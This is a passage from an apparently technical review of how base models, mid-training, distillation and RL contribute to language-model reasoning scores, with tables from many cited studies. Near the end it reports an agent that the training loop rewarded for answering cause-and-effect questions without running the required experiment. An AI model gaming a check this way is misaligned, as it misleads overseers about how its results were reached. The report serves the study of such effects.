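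SFT can also change the apparent effect of RL. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, RL applied directly to the base raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and RL then lowered pass@32 slightly but still raised pass@1. Both routes ended with about the same pass@32, so RL may have had less room to improve it after SFT. SFT also lowered average scores by 4 to 8 points on six tests outside mathematics, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

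### Mid-training as preparation for RL

If a base lacks useful habits or knowledge, a developer can try to add them through mid-training. *OctoThinker* tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, which had again responded poorly to RL that worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. Llama tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

The choice of mid-training data made a large difference to how much Llama gained from RL. Mid-training on either of two collections of mathematical web pages, each for 20 billion tokens, improved its scores before RL by similar amounts. The model then gained a lot from RL if it had been trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but with FineMath-4plus it gained little and still produced repetitive answers. In a longer run, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar scores before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it.

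The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then 20 billion more in one of three mixtures. Of the three 3B models, the one trained on long reasoning had the lowest average on the four main tests before RL (23.5%, against 25.5% and 27.3%). After RL it was slightly ahead of the other two and level with Qwen2.5-3B. But training on long reasoning made RL less stable, so the researchers had to change the prompt and raise the limit on answer length in stages.

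Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested mid-training on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens of web text, chat and worked reasoning. For three of the models, they report scores at each stage, averaged across mathematics, coding and science:

| Model | Pretrained | After mid-training | After RL | Gain from mid-training | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
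| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 | 18.3 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

The scores after RL come from the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly favours RL.

Some of the benefit of mid-training appeared only after RL. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained one copy of Llama with science data and another without it. The copy trained with science data scored 21.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the other scored 19.5%. After the same RL, they scored 36.0% and 24.8%, respectively. Changing the RL data usually moved the overall average by less than 2 points.

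The researchers also ran RL on four models without mid-training, and all four did much worse than their mid-trained versions. Three stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. But the RL problems were poorly suited to these models. The team chose the mathematics problems by having the mid-trained Granite model try each one 16 times and keeping those it solved exactly once. A model without mid-training would rarely solve such problems, so RL would have little to reinforce. Easier problems might have produced a smaller difference.

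Granite's results also varied a lot by subject. Without mid-training, it finished RL about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 lower in coding and 5 lower in science. Subtracting these differences from the scores with both stages gives a rough estimate for RL alone:

| Granite 3.3 8B | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9 | 2 | 23 | 11 |
| RL only | about 14 | about 4 | about 47 | about 21 |
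| Mid-training only | 49 | 11 | 29 | 29 |
| Both | 51 | 18 | 52 | 40 |

(These figures use RL data that included science, so the last average is slightly below the 41.8 in the earlier table.)

Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came from mid-training, and most of the improvement in science came from RL. On average, RL added about 10 points with or without mid-training, so for Granite, the credit each stage gets hardly depends on which is counted first. The order would matter for Llama and Mistral, whose science scores started near Granite's, at 20% and 27%, but fell after RL without mid-training. With mid-training first, RL added 15 points or more to each.

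Runwal and colleagues also found that mid-training changed Granite's parameters about 580 times as much as RL did. The size of the change is a poor guide to how much each stage contributed, since RL raised Granite's science score more than mid-training did.

With a fixed compute budget, the best balance between mid-training and RL may depend on how far the target problems go beyond the training data. Zhang and colleagues split their compute between the two, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. They estimated that one RL problem with six attempts uses as much compute as mid-training on about 20,000 tokens. On new problems of the same length, pass@1 was highest when RL got 20% of the compute. On longer problems, a larger share for RL worked better, but mid-training followed by RL still outperformed RL alone by 10.8%.

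### Mid-training on the model's own solutions

A model can also generate its own mid-training data. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B solve GSM8K questions using up to 64 approaches, such as working backward or breaking a problem into parts. They sampled 128 solutions for each question and approach, discarded those with wrong answers, and used a separate reward model to select the one that best followed the approach. They then fine-tuned Llama on the selected solutions before running RL.

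They measured average pass@64 on six mathematics tests:

| Preparation | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| One round of STaR | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per question | 47.7 | 48.1 |

The model trained with STaR had the highest average pass@1 before RL (13.0%, compared with 11.3% for the model trained on 16 approaches), but the 16-approach model had the higher pass@64 after RL. Variety in the solutions helped more than the number of questions. With the same number of training examples, 16 solutions to each of 463 questions led to better results after RL than one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

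On all six tests, preparing the model with solutions that had wrong final answers led to worse results after RL than no preparation. This seems to conflict with the Countdown experiments, where wrong answers did no harm. One possible explanation, which neither experiment tests, is that the Countdown model was a raw base that hardly ever backtracked, so it had a lot to gain from new habits. The Llama model here had already been through post-training, so it may have had less to gain from them and more to lose from incorrect mathematics.

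### Does mid-training count as base or procedure?

If the base is the model at the start of the loop, it includes mid-training. For all three models in the PRISM table, the score after mid-training was about 71% of the final score, which leaves about 29% for RL. If mid-training counts as part of the procedure instead, the base is the pretrained model, whose score was only 25% to 27% of the final score, and the procedure accounts for about three-quarters.

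Even this may overstate the pretrained models' ability. Most of their average came from the science test, on which they scored 20% to 27%. Its questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Counting mid-training as part of the base or as part of the procedure can also reverse the conclusion drawn from an experiment. OctoThinker's mid-trained Llama caught up with Qwen under the same RL. This shows that RL needs a good base if mid-training is part of the base, but if it is part of the procedure, the same result shows that a weaker pretrained model can catch up through better training afterwards.

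Whether to count mid-training as part of the base or as procedure depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to pretrain a new model or do more with an existing one should count it as procedure. In PRISM, mid-training took about 27 billion tokens and worked on models from four families. A developer deciding whether a model is ready for RL should count it as part of the base, because only the model's current abilities matter.

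Some of the credit may belong to neither. OctoThinker's long-reasoning mixture included solutions from DeepSeek models, so part of Llama's improvement was distillation.

Training on the self-written solutions was in effect one round of expert iteration, which is closer to a self-improvement loop than to mid-training, the term RRV and colleagues use. The loop raised average pass@64 by 1.8 points if that round counts as part of it, but by only 0.4 points, from 47.7% to 48.1%, if the round counts as part of the base.

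## Whether the loop adds ability or brings out what was there

Mid-training gives a base model skills and habits that RL can then reinforce. If reinforcing is all RL can do, the base limits what the finished model can solve, and a better loop only brings the model closer to that limit. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models before and after RL, giving them many attempts at each problem.

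### The case that RL only reweights

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that other researchers had trained with RL on GSM8K and MATH. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on tests of programming and of mathematics with images.

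An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems, 30 hard ones and 10 that neither model can solve, and RL makes the model better at the easy problems but worse at the hard ones:

| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 2% | 25% | 88% |
| After RL | 70% | 0.2% | 42% | 67% |

The real models behaved much like this. RL made high success rates more common, but it also increased the number of problems that a model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL version solved.

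Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model was likely to write the RL model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. Under the base, the RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base's own most typical solutions. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods only make the base's existing ones more likely. The sharpening theorems describe much the same effect for loops without a verifier.

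The perplexity test is the weakest part of the argument. It covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a single unlikely but decisive step. Suppose the base model gives every token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.8, except for one key token at 0.0001. The model is 8,000 times less likely to write this solution than if the key token were also at 0.8, yet the solution's perplexity is only slightly higher, at 1.27 instead of 1.25.

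### How much repeated sampling can show

Guessing doesn't explain the result. A model given many attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

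It is harder to say what a model can't do. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts and a fixed number of interaction steps. Taken literally, that includes almost every problem with a solution short enough to write. Some solutions become impossible if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, but then the boundary depends partly on a software setting.

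Yue and colleagues accept that unlimited sampling would prove nothing, but point out that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a fair reply for problems the base model solved. It doesn't help with problems the base model failed, because 128 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The RL model's lower pass@128 also doesn't mean that it can no longer solve the hard problems, since in the invented example it would solve 98% of them with 2,000 attempts.

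### What a reliable answer is worth

Even if RL only makes rare successes common, the gain can be large, because most users can't check 128 answers and need the first one to be right.

Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in a million tries. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now complete a task that it almost certainly couldn't have completed before in any realistic number of attempts.

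Current loops also leave much of the base model's potential unused. Yue and colleagues trained the same base with six RL algorithms and compared each result's pass@1 with the base's pass@256. The gap was more than 40 points for all six, and the best and worst algorithms were only 1.3 points apart. No loop could be expected to close the whole gap, but a better one could improve the model a lot without solving any problems the base can't already solve given enough attempts.

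### Longer and staged training

In RL runs by Yue and colleagues, longer training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. The team may have stopped too early to see new abilities appear, and they left open whether much more training could change the result.

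ProRL, a 2025 method based on prolonged training, provides evidence that the loop can add ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL enabled a model to solve puzzles with letters arranged on a grid that its base had done poorly on. The starting point seems to matter, as it did with direct RL on early checkpoints, which raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. A base that already solves most problems within 128 attempts has little room to improve on that measure.

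Sun and colleagues looked for a task on which a model had no detectable success at the start. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none of them.

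Ordinary RL, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, taught the model nothing because every attempt got zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stopped, with almost no programs that passed every test. The researchers then used this partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the success rate suddenly rose to almost 100%.

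Zero successes in 12,800 attempts suggest that the base model's average success rate was below about one in 4,000. Even if RL brought out an existing ability, an ability that rare is of no use to the base model's users or to an ordinary loop. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems like these need outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems, before RL can make progress.

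Partial credit is one such structure. It added information missing from the strict reward about which failed programs were closer to working, so the result is evidence that a better loop can help with the same base. It doesn't show that partial credit would work on every unsolved task, because the credit has to lead toward a full solution. The new skills also had limits. On other programming tasks, models trained with RL could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

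### Learning to combine skills

A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions that transform strings of text. They first taught a model the individual functions through next-token training, then checked whether RL could teach it to apply one function to the output of another, or to handle longer chains.

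The result depended on the problems used in RL. When they required only single functions, the model became very good at those but couldn't combine them. When they included simple combinations, the model learned to solve more complex ones, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Yuan and colleagues report that next-token training on the same data produced neither effect, so the gain came from the training method as well as from the problems.

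They also argue that the curves cross only on tasks where the base model already has a good pass@k. That criticism seems right for easy benchmarks such as GSM8K, but it is less convincing for the harder ones, since the base models also overtook the RL models on Minerva Math.

Other studies also found that practising skills separately is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after RL but almost always struggled with problems that needed two skills at once. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

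The type of loop matters too. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small model that learned to rewrite strings of symbols and whose pretraining data was fully known. RL enabled it to solve new problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

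Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, give a more limited account of what RL does. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forward. In others, it had the result and needed to find the starting number, which is easiest working backward. One version of the model learned only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both.

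All three versions were about 80% accurate before RL. After RL on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% on those problems and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model with both methods reached at least 95%. That model at first chose between the methods at random, and RL taught it which one to use for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during RL.

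Even before RL, a few samples from the third model would usually have included the right method, so its improvement would probably count as reweighting under a pass@k test. Yet the model learned a useful rule for choosing between methods and applied it to new problems. All three versions had about the same starting score, so that score did not reveal the difference.

### Whole solutions and component skills

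In *Primitives and Paths*, the paper with the two string operations, Qu argues that these results conflict only because the base models started in different states. Two measurements describe a model's state on a given task. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it can carry out each component skill when told exactly what to do. Because one missing skill can ruin a solution, Qu scores coverage by the weakest skill:

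$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the model's success rate on the $j$th skill that problem $x$ requires. A model with success rates of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 therefore gets 0.30.

The measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Complete solutions | Component skills | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Strong | Ordinary RL |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Strong | Examples of combined skills, easier problems or partial credit |
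| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one weak | Teaching the missing skill first |

On this account, the base models that Yue and colleagues tested were mostly in the amplification regime, and the string-function models were composition-limited. A fourth combination, in which a model often solves the problems but is weak at the component skills, suggests a measurement problem. The model may be using a different method from the one the researcher assumed, or may have memorised the answers.

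To find where a model gets stuck, Qu suggests giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If it succeeds much more often with help, it probably has the component skills but has trouble choosing or linking them.

Component skills alone were not enough for two of Qu's three models, which learned nothing from RL until they had seen worked examples of the two operations combined. The results for Qwen3-1.7B also show how the same RL procedure can look like reweighting or like new ability, depending on the preparation:

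| Preparation before RL | pass@1 before → after (%) | pass@64 before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| Both operations, no combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

In the third row, RL greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts. In the last row, the model could already solve most of them, so RL mainly made it more reliable.

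The first row is a problem for the theory. That model never practised the second operation on its own and scored zero on it in isolation, but it could use the operation in some combined solutions. The weakest-skill score would have placed the model in the acquisition-limited regime, yet RL improved it. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. The tasks were also very simple, and listing the component skills of a real mathematical proof would be much harder.

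### Better answers from better formatting

Before asking whether RL adds ability, a researcher has to check that the base model's score reflects what it can do. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 72.8%, nearly as high as the 73.6% from training on 1,209 problems. The single problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, because the base model could already do every step except the last with high probability, and the answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 for a cube root that rounds to 12.7.

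Wang and colleagues ran two comparisons that help explain the gain. They put the same problem in the base's prompt, with a solution that a model had written, and did no training. They also ran RL with a reward for any answer the grader could read, whether right or wrong:

| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base, usual prompt | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Base, one solved problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 75.4 |
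| RL on one problem, any readable answer rewarded | 65.4 | Not reported |
| RL on one problem, correct answer rewarded | 72.8 | 79.2 |

About 80% of the small model's gain appeared even when the reward had nothing to do with correctness. For the larger model, a better prompt gave 87% of the gain without any training.

About 40% of the untrained small model's responses on MATH-500 failed to finish properly and ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama 3.2 3B. When a second model checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response, the small model still scored 35.8%, so the grader wasn't simply missing correct answers in the wrong format. The Llama model, which already usually finished its responses properly, gained much less from training on the same single problem, going from 40.8% to 46.4%.

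The prompt can also lower the base model's score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, a standard conversation layout that these models hadn't been trained to use. Much of the apparent gain from RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only brought the model up to the score its base could already get without the template.

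In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found similar effects inside a model. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after RL on mathematics, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. RL mostly strengthened features linked to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and answer markers. Boosting these features in the model from before RL recovered about 80% of the performance gain from RL.

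They also scored answers with and without requiring the correct format. A short RL run raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when the format was required, but changed it much less when format was ignored. A further 2,000 training steps raised the score that ignored format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL also improved the model's mathematics, but more slowly than its formatting.

Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 29 GSM8K problems where the base model's most likely answer was wrong and the RL model was right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. This supports the reweighting view, but the base model's correct answers weren't rare, since it was right on 23.5% of single attempts and four attempts were enough to solve 60% of the problems. A harder sample might have included some problems it couldn't solve.

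Format also matters when a model acts as an agent. In Lorup (2026), *Openhagen Worlds*, agents run simulated experiments and commit to an answer, which a program checks. Expert iteration raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success on twelve families of tasks from 9.0% to 14.8%. Nearly half of the gain came from one family, group testing, in which the model had ended 59% of its attempts with an invalid action before this training. On the other eleven families, success rose by 3.4 points. The training data also included some successful attempts by stronger models, so part of the gain may come from distillation.

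Learning to issue valid actions is useful, but it is a different skill from planning experiments. The gains also depended on the starting model. Among fifteen discovery families, including three left out of training, success rose in all ten where the model had succeeded at least once before training. In the five where it had never succeeded, it gained at most one success per family.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

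A gain that comes from learning which answers are right should disappear when the rewards are random, but most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain remained. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that RL with random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

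Random rewards should have no consistent effect, because each answer is as likely to be reinforced as discouraged. One explanation for their effect on Qwen is clipping, a common limit on how far a single update can move a token's probability. Clipping can stop the upward and downward changes from cancelling exactly, and so favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen's tendencies include reasoning in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are and carry little information about the rewards.

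Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

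Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical skill, explains the earlier results. That goes too far, because novelty isn't the only difference between long calculations and competition problems, and a good problem-solving habit could help with one but not the other.

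*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for evidence of memorisation inside Qwen and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it assumes that the questions Qwen starts answering correctly during training were leaked, which is part of what it sets out to show.

Random rewards have also helped a model from another family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 on synthetic word problems. Even correct rewards barely helped checkpoints from early in pretraining. Later checkpoints improved with correct rewards, and some runs on mid-training checkpoints also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Leaked test questions alone can't easily explain this result. It suggests that a well-prepared base model can sometimes improve without any information about which answers are right, though the cause is still in dispute.

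Contamination could also weaken the case that RL only reweights. If a base model has memorised some solutions, it will probably recall them at least once in many attempts, which raises its pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested mostly Qwen2.5 models, on benchmarks that included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. But Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorisation on Minerva Math in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the base models overtook the RL models on that benchmark too.

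### Controls for a fair comparison

To show what a model learned from correct rewards, a study should start with the base model's best score, using a suitable prompt and a grader that accepts any clear answer. It should then compare correct rewards with format-only rewards and random rewards. The order of these comparisons affects how much credit each reward gets, just as order matters when dividing credit between the base and the loop. In the wind-pressure experiment, correct rewards added 7.4 points beyond format rewards. But training with correct rewards also teaches format, so some of the gain this comparison assigns to format could be credited to correct rewards instead.

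Test problems should be newer than the base model, or come from a program that can generate fresh ones. Problems from new competitions are uncontaminated, but there are few of them. AIME has 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Results from several model families and several training runs would help show whether a gain is specific to Qwen or to one lucky run.

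To show that a model has gained new ability, researchers need the whole pass@k curve, with a suitable amount of randomness for each model. RL usually makes a model's answers less varied, which can hurt it when it gets many attempts. When Yue and colleagues increased the RL model's randomness to match the base model's, it did slightly better, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Researchers also need success rates on the training problems, because a test on held-out problems alone would have missed the six problems Gemma solved in Qu's experiment.

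Extra attempts also use compute, so a fair test of the loop's practical value would compare the RL-trained model with the base model given the same verifier and as much compute for additional sampling as the RL run used. Comparing the RL-trained model with a base model fine-tuned on its own correct answers would show whether RL adds anything that this simpler loop doesn't.

Evaluations should also check how the model reaches its answers. In one Openhagen family about cause and effect, the model's success rate rose only from 11% to 14%. But it answered 19 of 24 questions about the joint effect of two causes without running the relevant experiment, up from 5 of 23. Its estimates from existing data were sometimes close enough to pass, so the loop had rewarded it for skipping the experiment.

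## What released models show about size, distillation and compute

Companies often publish scores for a finished model but not for its base, which makes the gain from iterative self-improvement hard to measure. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, disclosed much more about its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the base and several mid-training versions, and reports the results of trying RL on smaller bases.

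### DeepSeek-R1's base and its loop

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team made a first model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to this base, with no SFT. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and the required layout. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer during training. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the limit on answer length.

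The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which implies that pretraining the base model took roughly 2.7 million GPU-hours. Making the final R1 model took another 46,000 GPU-hours, so the two together used about 5.5% as much compute as pretraining.

The 62-point gain from 3.75% more compute overstates the loop's contribution, because the starting score understates what the base could do. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which was built on the same base with its own SFT and RL, scored 39.2% on the same test. The pretraining data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this exposure enabled the base to write plausible solutions, which RL could then select and strengthen.

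Leaked test questions probably explain little of the gain. The team removed pretraining text that shared ten-word sequences with the test problems, although paraphrases could have remained. R1 scored 75% on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model was trained, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 problems.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in stages. Two of these stages are informative because they trained the original base by imitation alone:

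| Model | Training applied to DeepSeek-V3-Base | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 15.6 |
| R1-Zero | RL | 77.9 |
| First intermediate version | SFT on a few thousand tidied R1-Zero solutions | 59.0 |
| Third intermediate version | SFT on 800,000 examples, mostly from an RL-trained version | 78.1 |
| R1 | The same SFT, then RL | 79.8 |

Training on a few thousand examples brought the base model 70% of the way to R1-Zero's score. With 800,000 examples, it matched R1-Zero without going through RL itself. The base model could therefore learn to reason this well by imitating solutions from models trained with RL. The final round of RL added less than 2 points on AIME, though it did more to improve instruction following and alignment with users' preferences.

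### Smaller bases under the same kind of loop

Before using the large base model, Guo and colleagues tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter one that uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. RL did work on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and the researchers concluded that its effectiveness depends heavily on the base model's capacity.

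Another of their experiments suggests that size is not the whole explanation. They ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. The mathematical pretraining may have made the difference, as in the Llama experiments with mid-training, but the team may also have improved its RL procedure between the two attempts.

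Guo and colleagues chose that model because it was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. Its pretraining text therefore couldn't have included o1's solutions. This makes the gain better evidence that RL can develop long reasoning by itself than a gain from a newer base model would be.

The team also tried the method behind AlphaGo, using tree search to find better answers and a second network to judge partial ones, but this worked less well than a simple loop on a strong base. Search helped when the model was answering questions, but the team couldn't get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model, because there were too many possible continuations and unfinished answers were too hard to judge.

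### Two routes from one 32-billion-parameter base

RL may fail on small base models because they lack the capacity to carry out the reasoning, or because they have the capacity but rarely produce a good solution for RL to reinforce. Distillation helps to tell these causes apart, because the teacher supplies the solutions that the student would otherwise have to find.

Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science. They trained another with SFT on the 800,000 examples used for R1, and did no RL on it.

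| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems. Both copies have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the gap of almost 26 points on AIME. The distilled copy shows that a network of this size can score at least 72.6%, but RL from the same starting point did not reach that score.

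R1-Zero scored 31 points higher than the RL-trained 32B model. Training the smaller model by imitation instead reduced the gap to about 5 points. On the large base, imitation and RL gave equal scores. On this test, then, the smaller base fell behind under RL mainly because it had trouble finding good solutions, and much less because of its limited capacity.

A better RL loop closes some of the gap with the distilled model. *DAPO* (2025) describes an RL system that trained the same base model to 50 points on AIME 2024, 3 more than DeepSeek's run, in half as many steps. That score is still far below the distilled model's. More compute might have raised it further, as it did in the longest scaling experiments.

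The distilled model still depended on a large base, because its training examples came from a model built on the 671-billion-parameter one. Once those solutions exist, many students can use them, and DeepSeek used the same collection for six models:

| Student | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 |
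| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 |

The student's base model still matters, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model remained far behind with the same teacher. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matched a Llama model five times its size on AIME, although the Llama model did better on the science questions. The bases differ in pretraining as well as size, and the two smallest Qwen models were specialised in mathematics, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

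Distillation can also outperform RL when both start from a model that already reasons. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already learned from a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised this score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies the training signal, raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU-hours. Distillation also raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left it unchanged. The tenfold difference in compute covers only this last training step and excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

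### When the RL-trained model wins

Another comparison seems to contradict DeepSeek's. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested the RL-trained DAPO model against DeepSeek's distilled model, both built on Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, DAPO scored 93.6% and the distilled model 91.4%.

The tests explain much of the disagreement, because a large advantage on very hard problems is unlikely to show on easier ones. The three sets were GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, which here means a larger selection from the MATH collection that MATH-500 also comes from. None is as hard as AIME, and both models scored at least 90% on all of them. Even in DeepSeek's own evaluation, the distilled model led by only 2.7 points on MATH-500, compared with 25.6 on AIME.

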